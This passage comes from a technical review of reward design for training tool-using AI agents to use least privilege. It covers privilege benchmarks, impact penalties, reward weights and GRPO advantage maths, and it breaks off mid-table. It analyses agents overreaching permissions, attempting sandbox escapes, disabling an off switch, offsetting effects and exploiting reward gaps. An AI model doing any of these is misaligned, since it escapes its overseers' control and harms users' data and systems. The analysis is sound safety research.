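This reference point changes during the task. Opening the whole workspace is over-privileged at first, but not after the calendar tool has failed. An envelope stays fixed, so unless the task's author had foreseen the outage, Tu and Tu's method would record an excess in both cases. The agent would be penalised for a justified escalation, though a small penalty would not deter it.

The ranking method also needs a rule for when an agent can rule a tool out. ToolPrivBench accepts one failed call, which is generous because each lower-privilege tool works on its second call. An agent that tries all three once and then turns to a broad tool therefore doesn't count as over-privileged, although one retry would have finished the task.

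A ranking suits tools that can replace one another, but much of an agent's work combines tools that do different things. In an example from Tu and Tu, copying information from a GitHub-like service into a database requires both access to an outside service and permission to write. Neither kind of access can replace the other, so it makes little sense to ask whether the lower-ranked one would have been enough. An envelope can allow both, and opening a password file along the way would still count as an excess.

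Envelopes can also handle interchangeable tools, but only if they are tight. For the calendar question, the allowance for scope would have to be lower than the workspace tool's score, or the two tools would look equally good.

An agent can learn to prefer lower-privilege tools in general only if it can tell which ones they are. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) tested the effect of showing agents each tool's privilege in a set-up where the narrow tools fail at first. The information alone often delayed escalation without preventing it. Combined with an instruction to use the least privilege, it raised the share of scenarios completed without a broad tool by up to 32.4 percentage points. If tool descriptions hide the difference in privilege, a training penalty can teach an agent to avoid particular tools, but the agent will have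 little basis for judging a new one.

### Who decides what is enough

Both methods depend on someone's judgement of what a task needs. Yang and colleagues' reviewers labelled each tool as fully sufficient, partially sufficient or insufficient. They judged it only by its name and description, assumed that the agent could use no other tool, and ignored whether it followed proper procedure. In one scenario, the user wanted to roll a service back from version 2.4.1 to 2.4.0. A tool that triggered the standard rollback was fully sufficient, and so was one that bypassed the usual controls, but a tool that only listed running components was not. The reviewers settled disagreements by discussing them with a third person. Checking descriptions is reasonable for simulated tools, which do whatever their designers specify, but somebody would have to run real tools to confirm what they do.

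Tu and Tu gave each task a reference solution, examples of wrong behaviour and a written justification of its risks. AI coding tools wrote most of the tasks under human supervision. Tu and Tu concede that the six scales, their weights and the envelopes "encode judgments that may not be completely correct".

Reviewers can agree closely when a benchmark's designers build it to have clear answers. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) writes that FORTIS, another benchmark of over-privilege, reports that its annotators agreed on 193 of 200 sampled labels. Most of the seven disagreements were about whether one coarse tool or several finer ones gave the agent less authority.

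Xu found that real permission systems often have no single smallest grant that is sufficient for a task. Microsoft and Google publish tables showing which permissions authorise which operations, and Xu built tasks from them by grouping related operations. One grant counts as smaller than another only if the other allows everything the first allows and more. By this test, between 29.8% and 33.3% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's cloud services, had no single smallest sufficient grant, compared with 3.2% of tasks for Google.

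In one of the Google cases, an agent needs to read information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. One sufficient grant covers 286 operations, 144 of which change something. Another covers 565 operations, but only 61 change anything. Which grant is smaller depends on whether the concern is how much the agent can reach or how much it can alter.

Ranking the grants on a single scale hides such differences. Microsoft gives nearly every permission a privilege level from 1 to 4. In one task, an agent could use either of two level 4 permissions, one reaching 355 endpoints (addresses at which software can call a service) and the other 11. In the two main modes of authorisation, Microsoft's levels were the same for 67.4% and 74.4% of the pairs of grants with no clear order. They were also the same for about 61% of the pairs in which one grant plainly contained the other. Much of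 the problem is therefore that four levels are too few.

Xu also offered six frontier models a mixture of minimal and larger grants and told them to choose the one that added the least authority. They chose a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, which would be a nearly perfect score on a benchmark of over-privilege. Xu then compared the options by the number of operations, the number of changes they allowed, the number of services they reached and whether they included administrative functions. In 22.1% of decisions, another option was smaller than the chosen one on at least one measure and no larger on the others. Xu recommends reporting the four measures separately, because combining them would hide a judgement about which matters most.

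Six separate scores preserve more of this information than a single level, but an envelope still sets only one limit for each score. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that one way of doing a task scores 0.5 for writing and 0.3 for scope, while another scores 0 and 0.6. An envelope that permits both must allow 0.5 for writing and 0.6 for scope, so an agent that combined the broadest parts of each would show no excess. A developer could write two envelopes and penalise only the smaller excess, but reviewers would have more work.

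Xu's percentages describe permission tables, and nobody knows how often agents face such tasks in practice. The tables list what a grant would allow but don't record how an agent uses it. Tu and Tu's broker would give a low score for writing to an agent that only reads data under the first BigQuery grant. The difficulty is therefore greatest when an agent has to decide which access to request.

### Earlier penalties on impact

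Researchers had to choose a reference point years earlier, when they tried to stop agents from causing side effects. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) wanted an agent to avoid breaking a vase while crossing a room, without their having to list everything it might break. They subtracted from the agent's reward a penalty for the difference between the world as the agent had left it and a baseline, the world as it would otherwise have been.

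Their measure, relative reachability, looks at how easily the agent could bring about each possible state of the world. If R(x; s) is the ease of reaching state s from state x, the penalty is the average, over all states s, of

max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0).

Breaking a vase makes every state with an intact vase unreachable, so it raises the penalty. The formula sets gains in reachability to zero, as Tu and Tu's formula does with unused allowances.

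Using the world as it was when the agent started as the baseline gives the agent a reason to interfere with changes it did not cause. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' simulations, a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. The agent takes the sushi off the belt because the starting state cannot be restored once the customer eats it.

Comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing solves that problem but creates another, which researchers call offsetting. An agent receives a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. The agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to remove that deviation.

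Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, moved the baseline forward at every step, comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent then incurs the penalty for saving the vase only once and gains nothing by putting it back. When Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline, every penalty they tried avoided both the sushi and vase problems.

Turner and colleagues' own penalty, attainable utility preservation, comes closer to measuring power. It sets the agent some extra goals and penalises actions that change how well it could pursue them. If Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect on goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing, the penalty is the sum over all the goals of

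|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

The penalty counts gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to pursue a set of extra goals. A penalty on losses alone would miss an agent that disables its off switch, because doing so makes it better able to pursue nearly any goal. In small grid worlds, five randomly generated extra goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour, so the goals did not have to resemble what the designer cared about.

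Moving the baseline also removes the reason to undo harmful effects. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The penalty for that future damage applies when the agent opens the door, and closing the door afterwards doesn't reduce it. Doing nothing isn't always a safe baseline either, since a car that does nothing on a motorway will crash. Lindner and colleagues concluded that offsetting, in which an agent undoes the effects of its own actions, remained unsolved.

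*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) suggested letting the task reward identify the effects that belong to the task, for example by rewarding the agent for as long as the vase is intact. An envelope uses the same idea, because a person states in advance what the task needs. It also removes the reason for offsetting, since a required edit adds no excess and reversing a forbidden edit doesn't lower the agent's maximum score. The agent therefore gets no credit for cleaning up after a mistake either, unless another part of the reward checks the final state.

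Impact penalties were hard to apply outside simple simulations. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) attributes this largely to their need to observe the state of the world, which an agent on the open internet can't fully observe. Authority is easier to observe because much of it is visible in the command. Measuring it also captures some behaviour that impact measures miss. An agent that reads a private file and does nothing with it has changed almost nothing, but it has used authority over secrets.

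*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts Turner and colleagues' penalty to language-model agents. Several overseers, which can be smaller models, score each action the agent proposes and a cautious alternative, such as deferring to a person. The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of scores, so an action is penalised even when an overseer rates it as better than the alternative. The system multiplies the penalty by a weight, subtracts the result from the agent's own rating of the action, and carries out the action with the highest final score. The weight rises after harmful outcomes and falls after safe ones, much as λ does in the Lagrangian method, but it changes while the agent is in use and without retraining the agent. In the paper's tests, the rate of violations came close to the chosen target.

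### What the six scores miss

Krakovna and colleagues rejected one early impact measure because it gave the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Taking the maximum over a trajectory has a similar fault. After one unnecessary edit with a writing score of 0.5, the agent can make 99 more like it without increasing the excess. The scope score doesn't help if each edit is narrow, because the broker scores actions one at a time.

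Tu and Tu partly repair this by adding a term that penalises excess at individual steps, up to a cap. If, hypothetically, each over-privileged edit added 0.05 and the cap were 0.2, the first four edits would increase the penalty and the other 96 would not. Without a cap, a long series of minor excesses could outweigh everything else in the reward. But once an agent reaches the cap, this term gives it no further reason to stop.

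An envelope also limits how much authority the agent may use, but not where it may use it. If a task requires an email to one colleague, sending it to another may produce the same six scores. Tu and Tu rely on separate checks of the final state to catch unwanted changes.

Such mistakes are common enough to make those checks important. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, looking for unauthorised actions such as changing the wrong item or contacting the wrong person. Unauthorised actions occurred in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate was 38.8% for ambiguous requests and averaged 8.4% for the other kinds of task. Ambiguity also makes envelopes harder to write, because the reviewer has to decide what the user meant.

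Authority that none of the six scales covers is not penalised, so training could teach an agent to exploit the gap. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that least privilege has to apply to the details of an action, such as the amount of a payment, and to delegation, where one agent passes authority to another. Tu and Tu have no separate scale for either. Unless the broker's rules reflect the amount in some other score, a payment of $10,000 could score the same as one of $10. An agent might also give a helper far more access than it needs for its task, and the broker would record this only if the handover or the helper's actions raised one of the existing scores.

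A developer can add scales for payments and delegation, but each one requires new rules for the broker and another number in every envelope. It is also unclear how much the existing six scales contribute, because Tu and Tu did not compare them with a simpler measure, such as one yes-or-no label per trajectory. They say that determining the scores' exact contribution would take further experiments with other ways of calculating excess.

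## Setting the form and size of the penalty

Once developers can measure excess authority, they have to add the measure to the reward as a penalty, and the penalty's form and size determine which policy scores best. Some additions to a reward never change which policy scores best, however large they are, so a friction penalty of that form would not change it either.

### Additions that cancel out

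Agents learn slowly when reward is rare. A robot rewarded only for leaving a maze may wander for hours before it earns anything, so its developer might add a small reward for each step towards the exit. This practice, known as reward shaping, can backfire. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), describes a boat-racing game that rewarded an agent for collecting items as well as for winning. The agent circled a small area, collecting the same items repeatedly, and never finished the race.

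Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping that can't do this. The developer picks a function Φ, the potential, which gives every state of the task a number. In the maze, the number might rise as the robot gets closer to the exit. Each step from a state s to the next state s′ then earns an extra reward of

Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a trajectory of three steps, the extra rewards add up to

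[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The potential of every state in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, and the same happens in longer trajectories. If the potential is zero wherever the task can end, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on the starting state. Every trajectory from that state gets the same addition, so their ranking doesn't change. An agent that loops back to an earlier state gains nothing from the loop, because it returns to the same potential. The general version multiplies Φ(s′) by a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, but language-model training nearly always sets that factor to 1.

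Shaping of this kind can still speed up learning, because some reward arrives earlier. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner with these extra rewards makes the same updates as one whose initial estimates of each action's value include the potential. The potential therefore acts as a first guess that experience can correct.

A developer could try to write the 0.2 penalty from the calendar example in this form. The potential would be 0 until the agent opened the workspace, −0.2 afterwards, and 0 again at the end of the task. The agent would lose 0.2 when it opened the workspace and regain it when it finished, whereas friction would subtract the 0.2 permanently. With the potential, the workspace tool would therefore still average 0.98, compared with 0.95 for the calendar tool.

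Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number doesn't change the best policy, but adding any term that does not come from a potential can change it in some task, unless the developer knows more about the task. Tu and Tu rely on this result, and every term in their reward apart from task success and evidence lacks the potential form. Even without that form, a penalty must outweigh what the agent gains by overreaching.

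### A weighted sum of eight terms

Tu and Tu give each trajectory the score

R = 0.60S + 0.20E + 0.10H − (0.20P + 0.05U + 0.75B + 0.05F_u + 0.12F_r).

| Term | Weight | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| S | +0.60 | Success at the task |
| E | +0.20 | Enough evidence for the result |
| P | −0.20 | Excess authority |
| U | −0.05 | Number of actions, and actions repeated in a loop |
| H | +0.10 | A correct request for a person to step in |
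| B | −0.75 | Severity of blocked actions |
| F_u | −0.05 | Malformed or unsupported actions |
| F_r | −0.12 | Forbidden reads |

Evidence counts only if the agent gathers it before giving its final answer. P starts with the weighted excess on the six authority scales. It also includes an extra penalty for excess access to secrets, a component for label confidence, and the capped penalty for excess at individual steps.

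Tu and Tu don't state the range of P or B. The calculations below assume that both run from 0 to 1, that S and E are each 0 or 1, and that any term not mentioned is zero.

| Trajectory | Score |
|---|---|
| Safe success | 0.80 |
| Success with full excess | 0.60 |
| Safe failure with evidence | 0.20 |
| Failure with evidence and full excess | 0.00 |

Suppose the agent has to commit itself to one of two routes. The over-privileged route is certain to succeed and scores 0.60. The safe route succeeds with probability q, so its average score is

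0.80q + 0.20(1 − q) = 0.20 + 0.60q.

This is below 0.60 whenever q, the probability that the safe route works, is below 2/3. Overreaching then has the higher expected reward, even at full excess.

If the over-privileged route can also fail, overreaching earns more expected reward when it raises the chance of success by more than P/3. That threshold is 33 percentage points at full excess and about 8 points when P is 0.25. In the calendar example, the workspace tool's advantage was 3 points, so any P above 0.09 would keep the agent on the calendar tool. A 33-point gain is a fairly low threshold for a serious overreach, such as taking administrator rights over a production database to fix a report.

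An agent often doesn't have to commit itself in advance. If it can see that the safe route has failed, it can try that route first and overreach afterwards, for an average of

0.80q + 0.60(1 − q) = 0.60 + 0.20q.

If q is above zero and the extra attempts add little to U, the agent does better by starting narrow and broadening later than by going straight to the broad route. After a visible failure, overreaching scores 0.60 and giving up scores 0.20, so the agent has little reason to persist with narrow routes that it expects to fail again.

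These figures depend heavily on the assumed range. If the parts of P could add up to 2, overreaching would have to raise the chance of success by 67 percentage points. If they could add up to 3, no gain in success would justify overreaching.

Blocked actions carry a much larger penalty. A blocked action of full severity subtracts 0.75, which reduces the score of an otherwise safe success to 0.05, below that of a safe failure with evidence. The true score would usually be lower, because a blocked attempt also counts as excess authority. With full excess, it would be −0.15.

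### Four tiers

Yang and colleagues, who built ToolPrivBench, give each trajectory one of four base scores based on its type. They then add an adjustment for response length and efficiency, clipped to between −0.6 and 0.1.

| Trajectory | Base score | Range after the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Completes the task with narrow tools only | 1 | 0.4 to 1.1 |
| Tries every narrow tool before any broad one, without such a success | 0.3 | −0.3 to 0.4 |
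| Uses a broad tool while a narrow one remains untried | −1 | −1.6 to −0.9 |
| Anything else, such as giving up early | 0.1 | −0.5 to 0.2 |

Premature use of a broad tool ranks last regardless of the adjustment. This holds even with a further penalty of up to 0.15 for responses longer than 1,280 tokens, which could lower the worst score for quitting early only to −0.65.

Completing the task doesn't raise the −1 either. In Tu and Tu's sum, success adds 0.60 however the agent achieved it, so a big enough improvement in the chance of success outweighs the penalty. Under the tiers, an agent that goes straight to a broad tool scores below one that tries a narrow tool and gives up, even if the broad tool always works and the narrow ones hardly ever do. This avoids the objection that a large enough gain can outweigh a finite penalty, because the gain never enters the score. It works only if the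 scorer detects every premature call, which is easy in a simulation that labels each tool as narrow or broad.

The order of the other tiers is less secure. With the full deduction, an agent that tried every narrow tool falls from 0.3 to −0.3, while one that gave up early can score as much as 0.2. A long but successful run with narrow tools can fall to 0.4, equal to the best score in the tier below, and the extra length penalty could lower it further. Yang and colleagues describe the adjustment as small, so these reversals may be rare. But an adjustment for length and efficiency will tend to penalise thoroughness, since trying every narrow tool takes longer than giving up.

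As Yang and colleagues define the 0.3 tier, an agent that has tried every narrow tool scores 0.3 whether it then finishes the task with a broad tool or stops. The reward therefore neither discourages nor encourages justified escalation. This did no harm in their training simulation, where each narrow tool works on its second call and the agent never needs a broad one. With real tools that can stay broken, a developer would probably want another tier, at 0.6 for example, for succeeding with a broad tool only after every narrow one has failed.

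### Graded or tiered

A graded penalty such as 0.20P distinguishes slight excess from serious excess, so an agent that narrows its access a little receives slightly more reward, even if its behaviour is still imperfect. It also suits work in which a broad action may be justified despite the penalty. However, the developer needs a credible scale for excess and has to accept that the agent will use excess authority when the added reward for success outweighs the penalty.

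Tiers only require the designer to rank the kinds of trajectory. The intended order is easy to see from the list, and if the gaps between tiers are wide enough, no adjustment can change it. But tiers give the same score to very different actions. If a narrow tool was still untried, opening a calendar with a slightly broad tool and replacing a server's configuration as administrator both score −1. After one premature call, the agent's base score is fixed, so it has no incentive to finish the task or avoid more broad calls.

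Developers face the same choice when they train models to keep their answers short. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a method called ThinkPrune gives zero reward to any answer over a token limit, while another, DAPO, applies a penalty that grows with the overrun. A hard cut-off is simple to state, but it gives the same reward to an answer one token over the limit as to one a thousand tokens over.

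A reward can also combine the two forms. Tiers could separate premature, justified and unnecessary escalation, and a small graded penalty within each tier could favour the narrower trajectories. The gaps between tiers would have to exceed the largest adjustment within them, a condition that the upper tiers in Yang and colleagues' reward do not meet.

### Penalising only the successes

Tu and Tu subtract the penalty whether or not the agent completes the task. In *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) instead penalise tool calls only when the answer is correct. Their method, OTC-PO (Optimal Tool Call-controlled Policy Optimization), is meant to train models to answer questions with fewer calls to a search engine or a code interpreter. It multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a factor that shrinks as the number of calls grows. A wrong answer scores 0 regardless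 of the number of calls.

In one version, the factor for m calls is

cos(mπ / (2m + c)),

where c controls how fast the factor falls. With c at 4, the value for the search experiments, a correct answer earns 1 with no calls, 0.87 with one, 0.71 with two and 0.50 with four. However many calls it took, a correct answer still beats a wrong one.

Wang and colleagues found that adding the two parts was unstable and let the model raise its score by making fewer calls without answering correctly. For example, suppose a model can't answer a question without searching and is right 40% of the time after four searches. Adding the factor to the reward for correctness gives searching an average score of 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, while a wrong guess without searching scores 0 + 1 = 1. Multiplying them gives searching an average of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and the wrong guess 0.

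Compared with training on correctness alone, the method cut a 7-billion-parameter model's searches from 3.28 to 1.04 per question on one set of questions, while accuracy fell only from 44.9% to 44.6%. A 3-billion-parameter model's searches fell from 1.74 to 1.01, but its accuracy dropped more, from 40.3% to 35.5%. These figures show the effect of penalising calls at all, not the advantage of a multiplicative penalty over an additive one.

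Multiplying success by a factor for restraint suits behaviour that is merely wasteful, such as an unnecessary search that uses time and computing power. Excess privilege can do harm even when the task fails. An agent that reads a password file and then fails has still exposed the passwords, but multiplication would give it 0, the same score as an agent that failed without touching the file. Under Tu and Tu's sum, a failure with full excess privilege scores 0.20 less than one with none.

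The multiplied factor and the weighted sum also differ when no narrow route can work. With a multiplied factor, any chance of success would justify overreaching, because the alternative scores 0. Under Tu and Tu's weights, the agent can score 0.20 by gathering its evidence and stopping, so overreaching at full excess has a higher expected score only if it succeeds more than one time in three. Their sum also avoids the worst of the idleness that Wang and colleagues saw, because it weights evidence and excess equally. Even a failed attempt with full excess scores no lower than doing nothing, as long as the agent gathered the evidence and had no action blocked.

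Another version of OTC-PO compares the number of calls with the smallest number that has so far produced a correct answer to the same question, and gives full marks for matching it. A developer could likewise set the reference level without reviewers by treating the least authority that has ever completed a task as sufficient. That would save the work of writing envelopes, but the reference level, unlike a reviewed envelope, would depend on what the agent had tried. If every successful attempt had overreached, the least excessive of them would earn full marks.

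### Steps, grave acts and requests for help

Both published rewards give a single number for the whole trajectory. Yang and colleagues' reward takes account of the order of the tool calls, and Tu and Tu's includes a capped penalty for excess at each step, but training receives only the total. If an agent made 20 tool calls and one was excessive, the score alone doesn't show which one. Group-relative training compares that score with the average for other attempts at the same task, so it takes many comparisons to isolate the effect of the excessive call.

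A separate penalty at each step would identify where the fault lay, but someone would have to decide how much authority each step needed. Even a harmless mistake in that standard would recur throughout a long task. The survey's warning about shaping also applies, because every added term gives the policy something new to exploit. A single score for the whole trajectory is enough for tasks with one decisive choice, such as the calendar question. Per-step penalties make more sense in long tasks, where the broker already scores each action.

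Tu and Tu penalise blocked actions separately, through B, which lets them keep the ordinary penalty on P low. If they instead raised the weight on P to 0.75, the penalty for full excess would deter the agent from justified exceptions as strongly as from attempts to break out of the sandbox. The weakness of B is that it applies only when an action is blocked. With B and P both at 1, the penalty for a blocked attempt is 0.95, but if the same action isn't blocked, B is zero and the penalty is 0.20.

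Suppose the agent has its evidence and can finish only by taking such an action. It scores 0.60 if the action goes through, −0.75 if the sandbox blocks it and the agent fails, and 0.20 if it stops. Attempting the action therefore has a higher expected score than stopping when the chance of a block is below about 30%. The penalty for forbidden reads and the extra penalty for secrets avoid this problem because they apply whether or not the sandbox blocks anything. Penalising every grave act by its severity, blocked or not, would be safer wherever the audits can detect such acts.

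H, the reward for asking a person, gives the agent a better option than overreaching or failing. An agent that gathers the evidence and makes a correct request scores 0.30 if the scorer doesn't also count the request as success. Overreaching at full excess is then worthwhile only if it succeeds more than half the time, compared with a third of the time if the agent's only alternative is to stop. Some of Tu and Tu's tasks are meant to end with a person taking over, and in those a correct request presumably counts as success too, for a total of 0.90.

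The bonus for asking has to be small and depend on the request being right, or the agent would hand over work it could do itself. Tu and Tu require evidence for the reason behind a request. Even if a scorer wrongly accepted an unnecessary request, asking would benefit the agent only when its own chance of success was below one in six, so a weight of 0.10 leaves little room for abuse. Yang and colleagues' agents have nobody to ask. The bonus helps less where approval is slow or people grant it without looking.

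### Choosing the weights

Language-model training usually combines reward terms in a fixed weighted sum. The weights are easier to judge when compared by how much of the reward for success the penalty cancels. With Tu and Tu's success weight of 0.60, and P again running from 0 to 1, each weight on P cancels a different share of that reward at full excess.

| Weight on P | Score for success with full excess | Gain in chance of success needed to justify it |
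|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.70 | 17 points |
| 0.20 (Tu and Tu) | 0.60 | 33 points |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 67 points |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 100 points |

A developer can start from the right-hand column and ask how much more reliable a broad route would have to be before a reasonable user would want the agent to take it. Ten points might be enough to justify reading a slightly larger folder, while even 67 might be too few to justify administrator access. A single weight can reflect both answers only if the scores for excess are far enough apart, so the developer has to set the scale and the weight together.

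Other terms also change how much gain is needed to offset the penalty. A forbidden read adds 0.12, which raises the gain needed at full excess from 33 points to 53, and one action can count under several terms at once. A developer who adds a term should therefore rescore a few typical trajectories and check that they still rank in the intended order.

Tu and Tu chose their weights by hand and did not test substantially different ones. They say that a much better combination may exist and leave the search for it to later work. Yang and colleagues also report results for only one set of tiers. Neither study therefore shows whether halving or doubling its penalty would have made the agent more restrained or less useful.

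## Training on the penalised reward

Tu and Tu use group-relative training, as do Yang and colleagues. This method compares each attempt with the agent's other attempts at the same task, so whether a trajectory becomes more likely depends on the other scores in its group as well as its own. Training can therefore discourage an over-privileged success in one group and reinforce the same success in another.

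### Scoring against the group

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the standard version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), to train a model on mathematics. The usual method before it, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model to predict the policy's reward and compares each attempt's reward with that prediction. GRPO uses the average reward of several attempts instead, so it doesn't need a second model.

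The training program first samples a group of trajectories for one task, often eight, and scores each of them. It then gives trajectory i, with score Rᵢ, an advantage of

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation.

The program makes every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model wrote in that trajectory more likely if the advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative. The size of this push is proportional to the advantage, but Tu and Tu set a limit of 0.2, so the push on a token stops once the token has become 20% more likely or 20% less likely than when the model wrote it.

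A variant called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", drops the division, so the advantage is just Rᵢ minus the group mean. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also removed a second division, by the length of the response. That division discourages each token of a long bad response less than each token of a short one, so an agent that overreached during a long attempt would be penalised less per token for it. Tu and Tu used Dr. GRPO, while Yang and colleagues used GRPO.

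With Tu and Tu's weights, the reward is 0.80 for a safe success, 0.20 for a safe failure with evidence, and 0.70 for a success with half the maximum excess (P = 0.5). Dr. GRPO gives the following advantages in four possible groups.

| Group of eight | Mean score | Advantage of safe success | Advantage of over-privileged success | Advantage of safe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 safe successes, 2 over-privileged | 0.775 | +0.025 | −0.075 | |
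| 5 safe successes, 2 over-privileged, 1 failure | 0.700 | +0.100 | 0 | −0.500 |
| 6 over-privileged successes, 2 failures | 0.575 | | +0.125 | −0.375 |
| 8 over-privileged successes | 0.700 | | 0 | |

When every attempt succeeds and most are safe, the penalty discourages overreaching as intended. Replacing one safe success with a failure lowers the mean reward to exactly 0.70, and training no longer directly discourages overreaching. Overreaching may still become slightly rarer, because safe successes become more likely and probabilities must sum to 1. When the agent only overreaches or fails, training reinforces overreaching despite the penalty. When all eight attempts overreach equally, every reward equals the mean and the agent learns nothing from the group.

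If a group contains s safe successes and f safe failures, the advantage of an over-privileged success with P = 0.5 is

(0.5f − 0.1s) / 8.

One failure cancels five safe successes, but only two at full excess. At P = 0.25 it cancels eleven, so a single failure in a group of eight is enough to reinforce mild overreaching.

Even with the friction penalty, overreaching to succeed earns more reward than failing, so training reinforces overreaching when a group of attempts contains only those two outcomes. The developer wants this if no narrower route works. But the rewards are the same when a narrower route works and the agent never tried it, so friction discourages unnecessary overreaching only where the agent samples some safe successes.

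A heavier penalty doesn't solve this. If it were heavy enough to stop training from favouring overreaching over failure, it would also remove the incentive for justified exceptions. Yang and colleagues' tiers can also teach the agent to give up. Suppose that in a group of eight attempts, six use a broad tool prematurely (−1 each) and two give up early (0.1 each). The mean reward is −0.725, so before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, overreaching has an advantage of −0.275 and giving up has an advantage of +0.825.

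### When the penalty is the only difference

Dividing by the standard deviation never changes the sign of an advantage, but it can greatly change its size. In the group with six safe and two over-privileged successes, the standard deviation is about 0.043, so GRPO turns the advantages of +0.025 and −0.075 into about +0.58 and −1.73. The penalty's size doesn't affect these results because only the penalty separates the scores in this group. If it were 0.001 instead of 0.10, the differences between scores and the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor, and the advantages would still be about +0.58 and −1.73.

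Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out how hard each group pushes when an answer is either right or wrong. Their algebra also covers any group with just two different scores. If k of G trajectories have the higher score and the gap between the scores is δ, the strength of the push is

- √(k(G − k)) / G under GRPO
- δk(G − k) / G² under Dr. GRPO

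| Group of eight | Training favours | Push under GRPO | Push under Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 safe successes, 2 over-privileged | Restraint | 0.43 | 0.019 |
| 6 over-privileged successes, 2 failures | Overreaching | 0.43 | 0.094 |

Under Dr. GRPO, the group whose rewards favour overreaching produces advantages five times as large as the group whose rewards favour restraint, because success adds more to the reward than the penalty subtracts. Under GRPO, the two groups produce equally large advantages, because each group's advantages are divided by the standard deviation of its rewards. This division therefore helps a small penalty influence training despite the much larger reward for finishing the task.

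GRPO also helps when safe successes are rare. Suppose a group of eight attempts has one safe success and seven over-privileged successes. The safe success has an advantage of 0.0875 under Dr. GRPO and 2.65 under GRPO. *What Broke & Why* (2026) treats such large advantages in lopsided groups as a fault, since they give extra weight to tasks where nearly all attempts get the same result. GRPO does give these tasks more weight than Dr. GRPO does, but Bay and Yearick show that an evenly split group still produces the largest update under either method. In their simulation of 6,000 tasks, GRPO improved on the hardest tasks, while Dr. GRPO stalled on them.

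However, GRPO magnifies meaningless differences as readily as meaningful ones. If a reviewer sets an envelope slightly too low, a needed action might reduce the reward by 0.002, and in a group of otherwise identical successes GRPO would penalise it like a serious fault. *RAGEN-2* (2026), which studies agent training, proves that random error in GRPO's updates has a lower bound that rises as the scores in a group get closer together. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved results when scores were noisy and made little difference when they were sparse and noise-free.

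Experiments with a single reward suggest that the choice between the standard method and Dr. GRPO hardly matters. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on school mathematics for 80 steps. The model reached 52.6% accuracy with the standard method, and 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs with Dr. GRPO. The average gain was smaller than the difference between the two Dr. GRPO runs.

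Dropping the division can seriously harm training when there are several rewards. *GDPO* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to call tools, with one reward for making the correct call and another for using the correct format. GRPO produced the correct format 76.33% of the time, averaged over five runs. Without the division, the figure was 0%, although accuracy barely changed. This result is the more relevant one because friction always involves at least two parts, success and a penalty. But Tu and Tu's model learned restraint without the division, so the harm isn't inevitable.

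A compromise is to divide by the standard deviation only when it is large enough. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) sets a floor on the divisor, proportional to the average size of the scores. With a floor of a tenth of that average, for example, the group with six safe and two over-privileged successes would have a divisor of 0.0775 instead of 0.043. The advantages would be about +0.32 and −0.97, and a penalty of 0.001 would make them a hundred times smaller.

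After the division, Rownak and colleagues also subtract a penalty from trajectories that break a constraint. They prove that a large enough penalty gives these trajectories a lower average advantage than those that obey the constraint. The proof requires at least one trajectory of each kind in the batch, so the method still has to sample safe ones. They tested it on a simulated hybrid vehicle that had to finish a 3,605-step trip with its battery near a target charge. The method kept meeting the target in 75.4% of cases on average, compared with 27.4% for PPO with Lagrangian penalties.

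### Several penalties at once

Dividing by one standard deviation causes another problem when the reward has several penalties, especially if their weights change during training. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) combines GRPO with the Lagrangian method, which adjusts the weights to meet set limits. If the reward and weighted penalties are added up before normalising, which is the obvious approach, every weight affects the total's standard deviation, so changing one weight changes the effect of all the others.

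Suppose success, excess authority and forbidden reads each occur independently in half of a group's trajectories. Their weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.5.

| | Success | Excess authority | Forbidden reads |
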